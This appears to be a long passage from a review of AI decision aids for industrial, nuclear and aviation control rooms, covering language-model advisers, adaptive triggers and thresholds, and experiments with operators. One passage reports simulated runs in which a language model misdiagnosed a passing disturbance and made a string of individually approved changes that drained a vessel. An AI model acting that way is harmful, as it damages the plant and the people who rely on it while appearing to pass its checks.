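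A neural network's output comes without an explanation, so the aid checks whether the agent's number falls within the diagram's range. If it does, the aid shows the operator the number; otherwise, it withholds the number and shows the range instead. For the failed controller, the agent chose 5.6, which was within the range, but a suggestion of 9 would have been withheld.

The check is useful and takes little effort, but it only catches disagreement between the agent and the diagram. If the nitrogen supply has failed and the diagram attributes the fault to the controller, any value from 4 to 7 passes and none of them will help. The same is true if a faulty flow meter gives both programs a wrong reading. Even when the diagnosis is right, the check can't distinguish a good value from a poor one within the range, whose upper end is 75% above the normal flow.

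It doesn't compare the value with the written procedure either. The agent's 5.6 is slightly above the 5.2 to 5.5 in the procedure that Amazu and colleagues reproduced for the same fault. The difference is probably harmless in itself, but the simulator's support panel shows the procedure directly above the aid's suggestion, so an operator who read both could lose time deciding which to follow.

### Language models as advisers

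The main drawback of an influence diagram is that somebody has to write down every fault, action and consequence, which takes a lot of work. Mietkiewicz and colleagues judged it infeasible to model the whole process for their third test fault, in the heat-recovery section, so they built a smaller model for that case alone. Large language models are attractive because they can use alarm lists and procedures that engineers have already written for people.

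In a typical design, software collects the live readings and alarms, looks up relevant procedures and equipment details, and puts them all into a prompt, and the model returns a diagnosis and a list of steps. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes such a system for a simulated reactor and distillation column. The lookup starts from the three most likely faults, the active alarms and the most unusual readings, then retrieves everything directly connected to them in a database of 680 linked items, such as pumps, limits and permitted actions. The model can then propose up to three commands, with a justification.

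In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a language-model assistant on physical equipment. Their testbed imitates a small nuclear reactor with electric heaters and three loops of circulating fluid. The software turned the sensor readings into labelled text and added forecasts from a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the equipment. It sent these to OpenAI's GPT-4o with the operating limits of 80 °C for the loops and 200 °C for the heaters.

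In the published example, the facility was idle and the user asked about raising the power. The model sensibly recommended withdrawing the simulated control rod from fully inserted to about 66% and warned the user to keep within the temperature limits. However, it also compared the idle readings with the forecast for higher power and reported "insufficient heat generation", although nobody had turned the heaters up yet. In an emergency, this kind of mistake could lead an operator to look for a fault that doesn't exist.

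Lim and colleagues also say the assistant gave detailed instructions, such as moving the rod in 5% steps with 30-second holds, but the answer they print only advises moving it gradually. They report that the assistant flagged impossible readings, such as a negative flow, but they give no error rate.

The demonstration shows that the connection works, but it provides little evidence of how good the advice would be in an emergency. The example was a planned power increase, with no fault to diagnose and no written procedure to retrieve. The study didn't measure whether operators made better decisions with the assistant. The twin's forecasts were also uneven, with temperatures off by about 3 °C on average but electrical output underestimated by 42%.

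### What newer models can diagnose

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models do much better. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) put several of them in charge of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use as a standard test. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5 kept the plant within its safety limits in all 39 runs, while the basic controls alone failed in 15.

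A simple table of rules did just as well as the language model at keeping the plant within its limits, because the plant already had protective functions that only needed switching on. But the language model was better at diagnosis: it identified the cause in all 15 dangerous runs, while the rule table did so in only two. This result matters more for decision support, since an operator who has to take over needs to know what is wrong. However, Alhazmi counted a diagnosis as correct if the model gave it at any point in the run, so some of the earlier answers may have been wrong.

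The results also depended on how the software presented the data. In one scenario, the plant had to change the composition of its product. When the summary listed the target and the measured value side by side, the model did nothing in any of the three runs, which left the product 13.6 percentage points off target. When the summary stated the difference between them, the model acted in all three runs and the gap shrank to 0.2 percentage points.

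Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested whether combining a language model with a conventional diagnostic program works better than using either one alone. The test used seven recent language models and 150 simulated runs of the same plant, each with one of six conditions to identify. The language models were right 64.7% of the time on their own and 77.4% of the time when they were given the answer from a simple statistical classifier. The classifier alone was right 83.3% of the time, more often than the combination.

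Choosing the right answer whenever either one was right would have scored 92.8%, so there was a lot to gain. The language models' main error was rejecting good advice. When their own answer was wrong and the classifier's was right, they failed to correct it in 140 of 295 cases, but they accepted a wrong answer in place of a right one in only 15 of 99 cases. The prompt may have contributed by stating that the classifier's answer was not itself physical evidence. But the models still fell short when Kim gave them explicit instructions for weighing the two sources.

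These results favour a design from Argonne National Laboratory in the US, which Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes. In this design, a program that uses plant data and physics identifies the fault, and a language model helps present the diagnosis clearly. The language model can still garble the explanation, but its role doesn't require it to override the diagnosis.

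Neither Alhazmi nor Kim tested the advice on operators. One let the model act by itself and the other scored its answers, so their results show how good the advice could be but not what operators would do with it. Work on nuclear control rooms includes proposals such as *NuHF Claw* (2026), an agent for supporting procedures. It also includes *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, a framework for evaluating language models that Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026) proposed at Idaho National Laboratory.

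### Faulty sensors and unfamiliar faults

An impossible reading, such as a negative flow, is easy to spot, but a sensor that reads slightly low is harder to detect because each value looks plausible. The best clue is that related readings stop agreeing. In a test by Vyas and Mercangöz, the monitoring software detected a biased pressure sensor from such a disagreement within a minute.

Identifying the sensor as the cause was harder. Across 20 fault scenarios, a rule-based program ranked a true fault first in 14, OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano model in 15 and the larger GPT-5 mini in 18. A common mistake was confusing a biased pressure sensor with a blocked vent. All three ranked a true fault in their top three every time, which is a good reason to show operators more than one possibility. Alhazmi included no sensor faults, so the perfect score in the dangerous runs doesn't cover this problem.

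A fault may also be one that the aid's designers never considered. Kim's classifier has six possible answers, and it would have to give one of them even if the real problem were something else. Alhazmi's models chose from a list of twelve diagnoses. The influence diagram for the tank distinguishes a failed controller from a failed supply, so a flow meter stuck at a low reading could look like a failed controller. The aid might then advise the operator to add nitrogen to a tank that already had enough. Language models can describe problems outside a fixed list, but these experiments restricted them to one.

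Sometimes the diagnosis is right but there is no good action to recommend. In four scenarios where the column lost its cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found that none of the single actions they evaluated would keep the plant within its limits. The right response was to escalate. An aid that always recommends an adjustment would waste the operator's time in such cases, so its options need to include "call for help" and "shut down".

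### Old procedures and invented steps

A language model that follows a procedure faithfully will repeat any mistakes in the procedure. If engineers replace a valve and don't update the document, the model may recommend a setting for the old valve. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) include the work of encoding plant knowledge and managing the model over its lifetime among the limits on using such systems.

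A procedure can also be correct but not match what the operator sees. Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, analysed 59 reported events at Chinese nuclear plants between 2021 and 2025. Interface problems, such as confusing labels or layouts, contributed to 42.6% of them. The odds of a departure from procedure were 2.35 times as high when such a problem was present. That figure is rough because there were so few events, but it suggests that an aid should use the names on the operator's screen, even if the written procedure uses different ones.

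Language models can also make things up. Vyas and Mercangöz tested fixed rules that required the model to cite its evidence and list the procedure steps it had followed. The rules often rejected proposals because the cited evidence wasn't in the plant's records, or steps were missing or in the wrong order. They helped the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the most, reducing the number of scenarios in which the plant stopped from 13 to 7 out of 20. They made little consistent difference for the three more capable models. All four models are far weaker than the best current ones, so these error rates probably overstate the problem for a new system.

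A real, correctly formatted command can still do harm. In a plant simulation, a drum in the distillation section began to leak at minute 10. An unchecked model lowered the target for the liquid level, which drained the drum faster. The plant shut down at about minute 23, whereas without any intervention it would have kept running until minute 46.

Asking a language model to review its own proposal was an unreliable safeguard. In one set of tests with GPT-5 nano, shutdowns rose from 9 to 11 with the review, perhaps because the model misunderstood the same things when reviewing as when proposing. Simulating each proposal for 30 minutes before carrying it out reduced the number to 5. However, the simulation was an exact copy of the plant, including its faults, and no real control room has such a copy.

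Even a good simulation can miss harm that builds up slowly. Three of the 156 runs that Alhazmi supervised with language models ended in a shutdown, although every action in them had passed its check. In one, the plant would have recovered without help, but the model misdiagnosed a passing disturbance as a compound fault and made a series of individually acceptable changes that eventually drained a vessel. A check on the whole sequence, or an operator who asked why the model kept making changes, might have caught the problem.

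### Advice that arrives too late

This checking takes time. In the tests by Vyas and Mercangöz, the average decision time ranged from 8 seconds for GPT-5 nano with no check to 405 seconds for a small model on a local computer with the simulation check. The researchers paused the plant's clock while the software worked, so the delays didn't affect the results.

These delays would have mattered in a real plant. The fastest fault, a failed pump, led to a shutdown 414 seconds after it began. Even if the slowest system had detected the fault instantly, the operator would have had only nine seconds to read the advice and act. Faster computers would reduce the delay, and slower emergencies leave more time. In one of Alhazmi's runs, the plant took about six hours to shut down without help, so there was ample time to allow three minutes for each decision. But at the formaldehyde tank, the written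 procedure gives the operator less than three minutes to find out whether the first remedy has worked.

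## Rules for changing the help as conditions change

Even a quick, correct diagnosis can be presented in a form that the operator has no time to use. An adaptive aid therefore needs rules for adjusting its help to its estimates of the state of the plant and the operator. Each rule has a trigger, the condition that sets off a change, and a response, the part of the help that changes.

### Triggers and responses

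Adaptive automation, an idea from the 1990s, can respond to the state of the environment or to the operator's state or performance, according to *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022). In an emergency, it makes sense to treat events and the time left as separate parts of the environment, because the same alarm can leave an operator an hour or three minutes to act.

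| Trigger | Example at the tank | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An event | The low-pressure alarm sounds | The help changes whether or not the operator needs it |
| Falling performance | The pressure is still dropping two minutes after the operator adjusted the valve | The operator has already lost two minutes |
| Estimated operator state | The logs suggest that the operator is about to fail | The estimate is often wrong |
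| Time left | The forecast puts the pressure in the danger range in four minutes | A wrong diagnosis makes the forecast wrong too |

The response can change how much information the operator sees, for example by hiding low-priority alarms or reducing a page of procedure to the next step. It can replace a written warning with a spoken one when the operator's eyes are busy. It can also change who acts, as when the aid offers to set a valve for the operator. A designer can pair any trigger with any response, but an unreliable trigger should have a mild response, such as highlighting a pressure graph.

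AdaptiveCoPilot changes the sensory channel, switching a pilot's guidance between pictures, sound and text according to workload, which it estimates from near-infrared readings of the brain. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025), a review of assistants for pilots and air traffic controllers, describes a test with eight licensed pilots in a virtual cockpit. The test compared the adaptive guidance with a baseline and with guidance that changed at random. More studies should include random changes, because they separate the value of a well-timed change from the value of getting more feedback. Pilots using AdaptiveCoPilot finished their tasks faster and spent more time in mental states that its designers considered optimal. The faster times are the better evidence, because the system was already adjusting its guidance to an estimate of the pilot's mental state.

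Help that depends on a single trigger often appears when nobody needs it. An assistant called FETA compares a pilot's gaze with the scanning patterns of 16 experienced airline pilots and says "check speed" if the pilot hasn't looked at the airspeed indicator for too long. When five professional pilots tried it, it slightly increased their workload and their speed errors in the easier landings. A pilot can safely look away from a speed that isn't changing. Causse and colleagues report that Schwerd and Schulte later added flight data to the trigger, so that the alert depended on whether the lapse mattered. The added data substantially reduced unnecessary alerts, and the system still caught real lapses.

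Gaze and airspeed make a better pair of triggers than two body signals because their errors are unrelated. For example, a badly fitted eye tracker doesn't affect the airspeed reading.

The alternative is to let operators decide when they need more help. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* cites research showing that people tend to be overconfident and inaccurate when they judge their own performance and workload. This is a good reason not to rely on an overloaded operator to ask for help, but a weaker reason not to let operators choose some settings beforehand, such as how much of the aid's reasoning appears on the screen.

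### Setting the thresholds

A trigger based on an estimate needs a threshold, which is the value at which the help changes. The right threshold depends on what the change would gain and what it would cost. If p is the probability that the operator is overloaded, B is the benefit of helping an overloaded operator and C is the cost of interfering with one who is coping, the change is worthwhile when:

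p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose, with invented values, that highlighting the pressure graph has a benefit of 4 and a harm of 1. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. Taking over the valve might have a benefit of 10 but a harm of 30 if the operator was already recovering correctly, so its threshold is 75%. On an ordinary shift, an alert from the 85% accurate detector described earlier is right about 10% of the time, so it justifies neither change. After a critical alarm, when it is right 71% of the time, it justifies highlighting the graph but not taking over the valve.

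An estimate near the threshold causes another problem. Readings vary from moment to moment even when the operator's condition doesn't, so the help can flicker on and off. The usual remedy is to set a high threshold for switching the help on and a lower one for switching it off. Engineers call the result hysteresis, and a thermostat uses it to stop a boiler from starting and stopping every few seconds. With invented readings taken every ten seconds, it works like this:

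| Time (seconds) | Estimated chance of failing | One threshold at 60% | On at 70%, off below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | Off | Off |
| 10 | 62% | On | Off |
| 20 | 58% | Off | Off |
| 30 | 64% | On | Off |
| 40 | 57% | Off | Off |
| 50 | 72% | On | On |
| 60 | 66% | On | On |
| 70 | 58% | Off | On |
| 80 | 61% | On | On |
| 90 | 48% | Off | Off |

The single threshold changes the display eight times in 90 seconds, and the pair changes it twice. But with the pair, the help first appears at 50 seconds instead of 10. At the tank, that 40-second delay is a third of the time the operator has to find out whether the first remedy is working.

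The gap between the thresholds should be wide compared with the random error in the estimate. If the true chance of failing stays at 60% and the error has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a single threshold at 60% changes the help at half of all readings, or every 20 seconds on average. With thresholds at 70% and 50%, a change needs an error of two standard deviations in one direction, which happens in about 2.3% of readings, or once in seven minutes. These intervals are only a guide because real errors last longer than one reading. A designer might also require each change to last a minimum time.

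*SAHRTA* (2020), a design for teams of people and robots, warns that frequent switching may create a "yo-yo effect" that increases workload. It adds that switching too rarely may not improve performance, and leaves the right frequency as an open question.

Besides noise, another reason to keep the help steady is that an operator has to reorient after every change. *Optimal automation under overdispersed discrete risk* (2025), a mathematical model, assumes a penalty for changing the level of automation, so the best level depends on the previous one even if current conditions are identical. In the model's high-stress conditions, each extra unit of automation in the previous period raised the current optimum by about 0.47 units. That number comes from a calibrated model and shouldn't be used to set thresholds, but the reasoning applies to a control room. Small steps are also better in the model,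 because the penalty is disproportionately larger for large changes. An aid can adjust the amount of information on a screen in small steps, but there is no sensible halfway point between the operator controlling a valve and the machine controlling it.

Separate thresholds for turning the help on and off work only if the estimate can fall as well as rise. The model that Abbas and colleagues proposed seems to only let the estimate rise, in which case it would never fall to the lower threshold and the help would stay on until someone reset it.

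### FOCUS and the startled pilot

A startled pilot needs help within seconds, and one flying alone has no colleague to take over. Duchevet, Vo and colleagues (2024) designed an assistant for this situation called FOCUS (Flight Operational Companion for Unexpected Situations). It has two responses, calming the pilot and directing their attention.

To calm the pilot, FOCUS slowly brightens and dims the cockpit lighting and the edges of a screen. The pilot breathes in time with the light, taking one breath every ten seconds. A wristband taps out an artificial pulse of 60 beats a minute, because research suggests that feeling a slow heartbeat can reduce anxiety and lower a person's own heart rate. A display also shows the pilot's actual heart rate, which helps explain why the calming features have come on.

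FOCUS uses sounds and visual cues to point out information the pilot may have missed. A score on the screen shows how well the pilot is monitoring the flight. Next to it, a small copy of the main flight display marks the areas the pilot should check to improve the score. The score measures where the pilot has looked, so it could rise while the pilot still misunderstands the problem.

The breathing guide fits what researchers know about startle. If startle impairs a pilot's thinking for 30 to 60 seconds, there is time for three to six breaths before the pilot is ready to make a complicated decision. But some emergencies require action sooner, and breathing to a rhythm is itself a task. *Strategies to manage human factors in mixed reality helicopter pilot training* (2025), a review of ways to keep trainees comfortable and focused, advises against breathing exercises during active flying tasks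 because keeping up the technique may add mental load and distract the trainee. It recommends them before training or during breaks. The review considered deliberate breathing from the diaphragm. Following a light at the edge of vision may take less effort, but only a trial can show whether it does for a pilot who has just hit a flock of birds.

In the published trial, five qualified pilots used FOCUS in an Airbus A320 simulator, and Duchevet and colleagues report that the pilots saw it as a valuable addition to the cockpit. This is useful feedback on a prototype, but it doesn't establish that FOCUS reduces stress or helps pilots recover better. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, the EU's page for a project that included a startle assistant, lists a second validation report on work done after the first trials. The 2025 review by Causse and colleagues,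 several of whom developed FOCUS, still gives the five-pilot trial as the evaluation of FOCUS.

The review also lists automatic startle detection as a future addition, so the trial tested the responses without the trigger that would make the system fully adaptive. Detection is difficult, although Sharma and colleagues distinguished startle from surprise with 85.7% accuracy in a small laboratory study. FOCUS would probably still help if it sometimes confused the two, since a surprised pilot could ignore the pulsing light and still benefit from a pointer to the instrument they had missed. Constant false alarms would be worse, because a pilot who had seen the light pulse during ten uneventful descents would have little reason to breathe in time with it during an engine failure.

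### When failure looks likely: more machine authority

With FOCUS, the pilot still does the flying. It is harder to decide whether an aid should take on more of the work when the operator is struggling.

Abbas and colleagues propose a system that would ask to automate the recovery if their model predicts high workload, poor situation awareness or imminent failure. It would start only once the operator confirmed. They propose this mainly because, in the alarm-flood scenario, the operator has to manage the reactor's temperature while a colleague works on the fault outside, and the software can adjust the controls faster than a person can. They developed their list of possible uses from interviews with control-room operators, industry experts and decision-makers.

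The reinforcement-learning agent calculates its recommended setting from the state of the plant at that moment. If an operator takes 40 seconds to find the right screen, the value they enter is meant for conditions that have already changed. Abbas and colleagues say the agent would need to account for this delay. Automation mostly avoids the problem, although the delay before the operator confirms would remain.

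The researchers have not yet tested this part of the design with people. In their simulator experiment, the system never offered to automate the recovery in response to the model's prediction that a participant would fail.

COGPIT, an early 2000s cockpit project that Causse and colleagues describe, could issue an alert, suggest a correction or temporarily take control, depending on how impaired the pilot was. CODA, a more recent assistant for air traffic controllers, measures the controller's brain activity, skin conductance and pulse, along with traffic and task load. A decision tree then selects no automation, partial delegation or full delegation of tasks. CODA uses predicted as well as current conditions, so it can add automation before the controller is overloaded.

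IPTC-UPM, a research centre in Madrid, reports that CODA's final trials showed improvements in workload, stress and fatigue, and that controllers responded positively to how it allocated tasks. The trials moved the idea from the first to the second of nine technology readiness levels, so it is still far from use in a working control centre.

### NuHF-Claw: tighter limits as risk rises

NuHF-Claw, the nuclear control-room agent, has the opposite rule. When it estimates that the risk is low, it may help the operator navigate the screens. When it detects overload or a high chance of error, it can only suggest actions and explain the risk, and the operator must approve each action before it is carried out. The reasons given in *NuHF Claw* are that language models can invent plausible but unsafe steps and that a machine with too much freedom erodes the operator's authority.

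To estimate risk, the system first matches the written procedure to the buttons and menus on the operator's screens. A simulated operator then works through those screens. The simulation uses ACT-R, a long-established computer model of human thought that includes the time people take to see, remember and move. A language model separately estimates the probability of a mental error from conditions such as task complexity. Finally, a Bayesian network combines this probability with the chance of running out of time and sets the limits on what the agent may do.

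The chance of running out of time is the probability that the operator needs longer than the emergency allows. *NuHF Claw* assumes that the time needed follows a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve in which a few people take much longer than most, with a spread parameter of 0.28. If the median time is 100 seconds and the emergency allows 150, then:

P(time needed > 150) = 1 − Φ(ln(150 ÷ 100) ÷ 0.28) ≈ 7%

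Here ln is the natural logarithm and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. If the emergency allows only 120 seconds, which is 30 seconds less, the probability more than triples, to about 26%. A small error in forecasting the available time could therefore move the agent from one set of limits to the other.

The evidence for NuHF-Claw comes from a reactor-shutdown procedure on a full-scale simulator of a gas-cooled reactor. Three graduate students took part according to the description of the experiment, but a later passage refers to six participants. Six seems more likely, because each person spent 20 to 40 minutes on the task and the recordings total about three hours, more than three people could have produced. An incentive to finish quickly was meant to imitate the pressure of an emergency. The students also marked every step on a card before and after doing it, which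 eliminated skipped steps. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether the system predicts them, although they are a likely mistake in a real emergency.

*NuHF Claw* reports that the simulated operator's times closely matched the recorded cursor movements and that its workload estimates agreed with questionnaires. It does not compare people working with and without the agent's help, and it leaves trials with working control-room crews to future research. The experiment therefore provides limited support for the predictions but does not support the rule that follows from them.

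An average workload score can also hide overload. The simulated lead operator scored 100 out of 100 for mental demand, time pressure and effort, but only 55.83 overall, because low physical demand, low frustration and a good performance rating brought the average down. A threshold of 60 on the overall score would have classed this operator as coping. A better rule would respond when any critical measure reaches its limit.

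The language model's error estimate is also slow, taking up to 150 seconds in complex situations. That may be acceptable in a shutdown procedure that lasts half an hour. At the formaldehyde tank, an estimate that took that long would arrive after the operator had finished the two-minute test of the first remedy, and it would describe the operator as they were at the start. The paper lists reducing this delay as future work.

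### Which rule is better under overload?

Both designs require the operator's approval. In the design by Abbas and colleagues, an overloaded operator would hand over a whole recovery with one confirmation, while in NuHF-Claw the operator would decide on each suggested action.

Approving the whole recovery plan once is much less work than approving each step. But an operator who can't keep up with the alarms probably can't judge the plan either, so their approval may be a weak safety check. Step-by-step approval gives them more chances to catch a mistake, but it takes time they may not have, and the repeated requests could add to the overload.

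A simple calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Let m be the chance that the machine's recovery plan is wrong and c the chance that the operator catches the mistake before approving it. If catching it always leads to a safe recovery, which is generous to the machine, the chance of failure after handing over is:

m × (1 − c)

Suppose an overloaded operator who works through the suggestions one at a time fails in 40% of emergencies, mostly by running out of time. If the machine's plan is wrong 10% of the time and the operator catches only a fifth of those mistakes, handing control to the machine fails in 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%, of cases, so the machine should have more authority. But operators tend to be overloaded when something unusual is happening, and unusual faults are also hard for the software to diagnose. If the machine is wrong 60% of the time in those emergencies, handing it control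 fails in 48% of them, which is worse than the operator's 40%. With these numbers, the two options fail equally often when the machine is wrong half the time.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the conditions that overload people also cause the machine to make errors. To find out, researchers would need to measure the machine's accuracy in the emergencies where operators fail, rather than its average accuracy.

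A simulator experiment could show which of the two rules works better. Trained operators would face the same faults with the same aid. Once the aid predicted failure, the software would randomly assign each operator to one of three conditions: an offer to automate the recovery, suggestions that each need approval, or no change in the help. The aid's diagnosis would be right in some runs and wrong in others, preferably because the fault is not on its list. The researchers would record how often the plant stayed safe, how long the recovery took, how many wrong actions operators approved and how well they resumed control afterwards.

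A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failures from 40% to 20% would need about 80 operators in each condition for right diagnoses and another 80 for wrong ones. That makes about 480 people in total, or fewer if each completed several runs. No one has tested either design in this kind of trial, even with a few people.

Until someone runs one, there is a good case for dividing the work by task. CODA can take over non-critical aircraft so that the controller can concentrate on the most important decisions. At the formaldehyde plant, an aid could hold the tank pressure steady, a narrow task with a known safe range, while the operator dealt with the reactor. This would give the machine more authority over the part it handles reliably and leave the operator with fewer things to approve.

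A design also needs a rule for when the operator doesn't answer. If the system waits for an answer, the most overloaded operators get no help, because they are the least likely to respond. If it goes ahead after ten seconds, it becomes an automatic controller that the operator can veto, rather than decision support.

### Matching the collaboration to the time available

Because wind and solar power vary with the weather, power-grid operators have narrower safety margins and face more frequent congestion, which occurs when lines can't safely carry all the power flowing through them. TenneT, which runs high-voltage grids in the Netherlands and Germany, uses a tool called GridOptions that gives its operators context and recommendations. Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster argue in *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* that such tools still offer only one-way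 assistance. They propose two-way collaboration, with a separate pattern and separate screen guidelines for each timeframe.

For example, if a power line is likely to overload tomorrow afternoon, the operator can ask for several plans, reject one because a repair crew will be at a substation, and get a revised version. With ten minutes left, the operator may have time to compare two options the software has already checked. With only seconds left, conversation is useless and automatic protection has to act.

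This work by Viebahn and colleagues is a design study, so it provides a structure for such rules rather than measured results. But time left has an advantage as a trigger, because it comes from the state of the grid or plant and needs no guess about anybody's mind. The relevant figure is the time available for a decision, which is shorter than the time until damage occurs:

time to decide = time until damage − time to carry out the action − time for the action to work

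Suppose the tank will reach its danger range in six minutes, the operator needs 30 seconds to switch to the backup nitrogen, and the backup takes two minutes to come on. The operator then has three and a half minutes to decide. If the aid spent two and a half minutes estimating the risk of human error, the operator would have only one minute left. A sensible rule would have the aid skip the estimate and show a single recommendation with a short reason.

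The time left doesn't show whether the operator is coping, and two people with three minutes each may need quite different help. The system could use the time left to set outer limits, such as the maximum number of options to show, and use the less reliable estimates of the operator's state only for smaller adjustments.

### Changes the operator doesn't notice

Every rule so far depends on the operator knowing that the help has changed. Suppose the aid takes over the nitrogen valve with the operator's approval, and the operator turns to the reactor. Three minutes later, the estimate of overload drops below the lower threshold, and the aid returns control of the valve to the operator and displays a message on the screen. If the operator misses the message, they think the aid is still holding the pressure when nobody is. Researchers call it mode confusion when a person acts as if the system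 were in a different mode from the one it is in.

Changing how much information the aid shows can cause it too. After the aid hides low-priority alarms, a pump's absence from the alarm list could mean that nothing is wrong with it or that the aid has filtered out its alarm. An operator who doesn't know the filter is on will assume the pump is fine. A line reading "14 alarms hidden" would remove most of the ambiguity and take up little space.

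In the formaldehyde simulator, the box for acknowledging advice starts blinking whenever the advice changes. This makes the change easier to notice on a quiet screen, but it may be missed in an alarm flood, when the alarm list already draws most of the operator's attention. Blinking also doesn't show what has changed. When the aid revises its diagnosis from a failed controller to a failed nitrogen supply, the operator needs to know that the valve setting they have just entered won't work. Showing the old advice crossed out above the new, with the reading that changed the diagnosis, would make this clear.

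CODA's display shows who is doing what by listing the controller's flights in one column and the machine's in another. A diagram shows the combination of mental state, tasks and traffic behind the current mode. The columns are probably more useful in a busy moment because a controller can check them at a glance, while the diagram explains the change but takes time to read.

The machine should hand control back at least as carefully as it takes it. The plan for the formaldehyde plant requires the operator to confirm before the machine starts a recovery. Requiring confirmation before the machine hands control back would also prevent a period when neither controls the valve, because the machine would keep holding the pressure until the operator confirmed that they had taken over.

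## Measured effects on speed, errors and workload

Few of these rules for adjusting the help an operator gets have been tested beyond small trials. The aid in the formaldehyde simulator is better documented than most, because researchers compared people working with and without it and published their times, ratings and physiological signals.

### The formaldehyde-plant experiment

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 92 volunteers in four groups. The first group had paper procedures and a plain alarm list. The second had the same procedures and a list that used colour to show which alarms were most urgent. The third also had the procedures on screen, and the fourth had all of this plus AI suggestions. Comparing the last two groups therefore measures the effect of the AI suggestions.

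Abbas and colleagues report a total of 47 people in those two groups, but their group sizes, 23 without the aid and 25 with it, add up to 48. They compared response times using 21 people from each group.

Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25. They watched a five-minute video and trained for 30 to 45 minutes. They then faced the failed pressure controller, the failed nitrogen supply and a cooling fault that set off an alarm flood, always in that order. Because the hardest fault came last, tiredness may have made it look harder than it was. People in the AI group could follow the suggestions, the on-screen procedures or both.

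The aid adapted to the plant but not to the person using it. Abbas and colleagues fitted their model of operator failure to the logs afterwards, so no participant received help that depended on the model.

### Faster responses to the simpler faults

The table gives average times in seconds from the start of the fault. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the aid had no effect.

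| Fault | What the researchers timed | Without aid | With aid | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed controller | Switching the nitrogen valve to manual | 276 | 107 | below 0.005 |
| Failed controller | Last adjustment of the valve | 339 | 259 | 0.07 |
| Failed supply | Switching the nitrogen valve to manual | 267 | 63 | below 0.005 |
| Failed supply | Switching to the backup | 361 | 155 | below 0.005 |
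| Alarm flood | Switching the cooling water to manual | 190 | 117 | 0.14 |
| Alarm flood | Last action before the temperature spiked | 788 | 680 | 0.08 |

People with the aid took their first step almost three minutes sooner when the controller failed and more than three minutes sooner when the supply failed. This is a large gain, because the tank's written procedure allows two minutes to try the first remedy.

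Much of the gain probably came from an earlier warning. The aid can identify a fault before any alarm sounds, whereas people without it mostly had to wait for the alarm. In the controller fault, the unaided group also took their first steps at more similar times (a standard deviation of 46 seconds, against 131 in the aided group), as would be expected if most of them were reacting to the same alarm.

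After the first step, people with the aid were no quicker than those without it. In the supply fault, both groups took about a minute and a half to get from the first step to the backup. In the controller fault, the aided group took 152 seconds from the first step to the last valve adjustment, while the other group took 63. The aided group may have spent some of that extra time on useful fine-tuning as the recommended value changed. An earlier alarm without advice might have produced much of the aid's benefit, but no group had one.

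The preprint by Abbas and colleagues reports higher "overall performance" for the group without the aid in its results section, but for the group with the aid in its discussion. In the published version, both sections report a higher score for the aided group. The statistical tests support the published version for the two tank faults (p < 0.005 and p ≈ 0.05) but show no difference in the alarm flood.

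For the tank faults, this score is another measure of speed. In *Managing the unexpected*, the fastest quarter of participants counted as "optimal", the next quarter as "good" and everyone else as "poor". Half the participants would therefore have been rated "poor" even if all had saved the tank.

### Accuracy and safety

Abbas and colleagues also report that people with the aid followed the procedures more accurately, but they read this from a plot and didn't test it. They measured accuracy as a squared error, so a higher number should mean worse performance. They seem to have reversed the scale, since higher accuracy correlated with faster recovery of the plant, but they don't say so.

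The measure is also slightly biased against the aid because it compares each setting with the middle of the procedure's range. For the failed controller, the middle is 5.35, so an operator who entered the aid's recommended 5.6 would lose marks, even though the aid had calculated that value for the plant's condition at the time.

Plant safety is the most important outcome, and Abbas and colleagues found it was nearly the same in both groups, again without a statistical test. Nearly everyone succeeded in the controller fault, which left almost no room for improvement. The supply fault left more room, but the experiment was too small to detect a moderate improvement in safety, because one extra success in a group of 21 raises the success rate by nearly five percentage points.

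Other research gives some reason to expect fewer errors. Abbas and colleagues cite an experiment by Hsieh and colleagues in which 32 graduate students used an aid to identify the right procedure for an abnormal event at a nuclear plant. The aid reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. An aid can find the right procedure mostly by searching, and this is a narrower task than recovering a plant.

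### Trouble in the alarm flood

Operators most needed help with the third fault, since most people failed it. The right response is to call the supervisor, who sends someone to fix the cooling system, and to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18-minute run ends.

The last row of the table appears to show how long operators kept the reactor under control, not how quickly they responded. *Managing the unexpected* defines response time for this fault as survival time, with a target of 1,080 seconds, and the averages of 788 seconds without the aid and 680 with it fit that definition. If that definition applies, people with the aid lost control almost two minutes earlier. The difference could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that the aid helped in the flood.

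Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* that they observed sessions in which the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the others, but no participant managed to do so. Some participants never called the supervisor.

Several people didn't notice a suggestion from the aid straight away, and others skipped important steps while following one. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the aid only when they realised they had no time for a procedure. People who tried to follow both sometimes thought they conflicted, lost trust in the aid and stopped using it. The small mismatch between the aid's valve setting and the procedure's could have caused this, although Amazu and colleagues don't say which disagreements people noticed.

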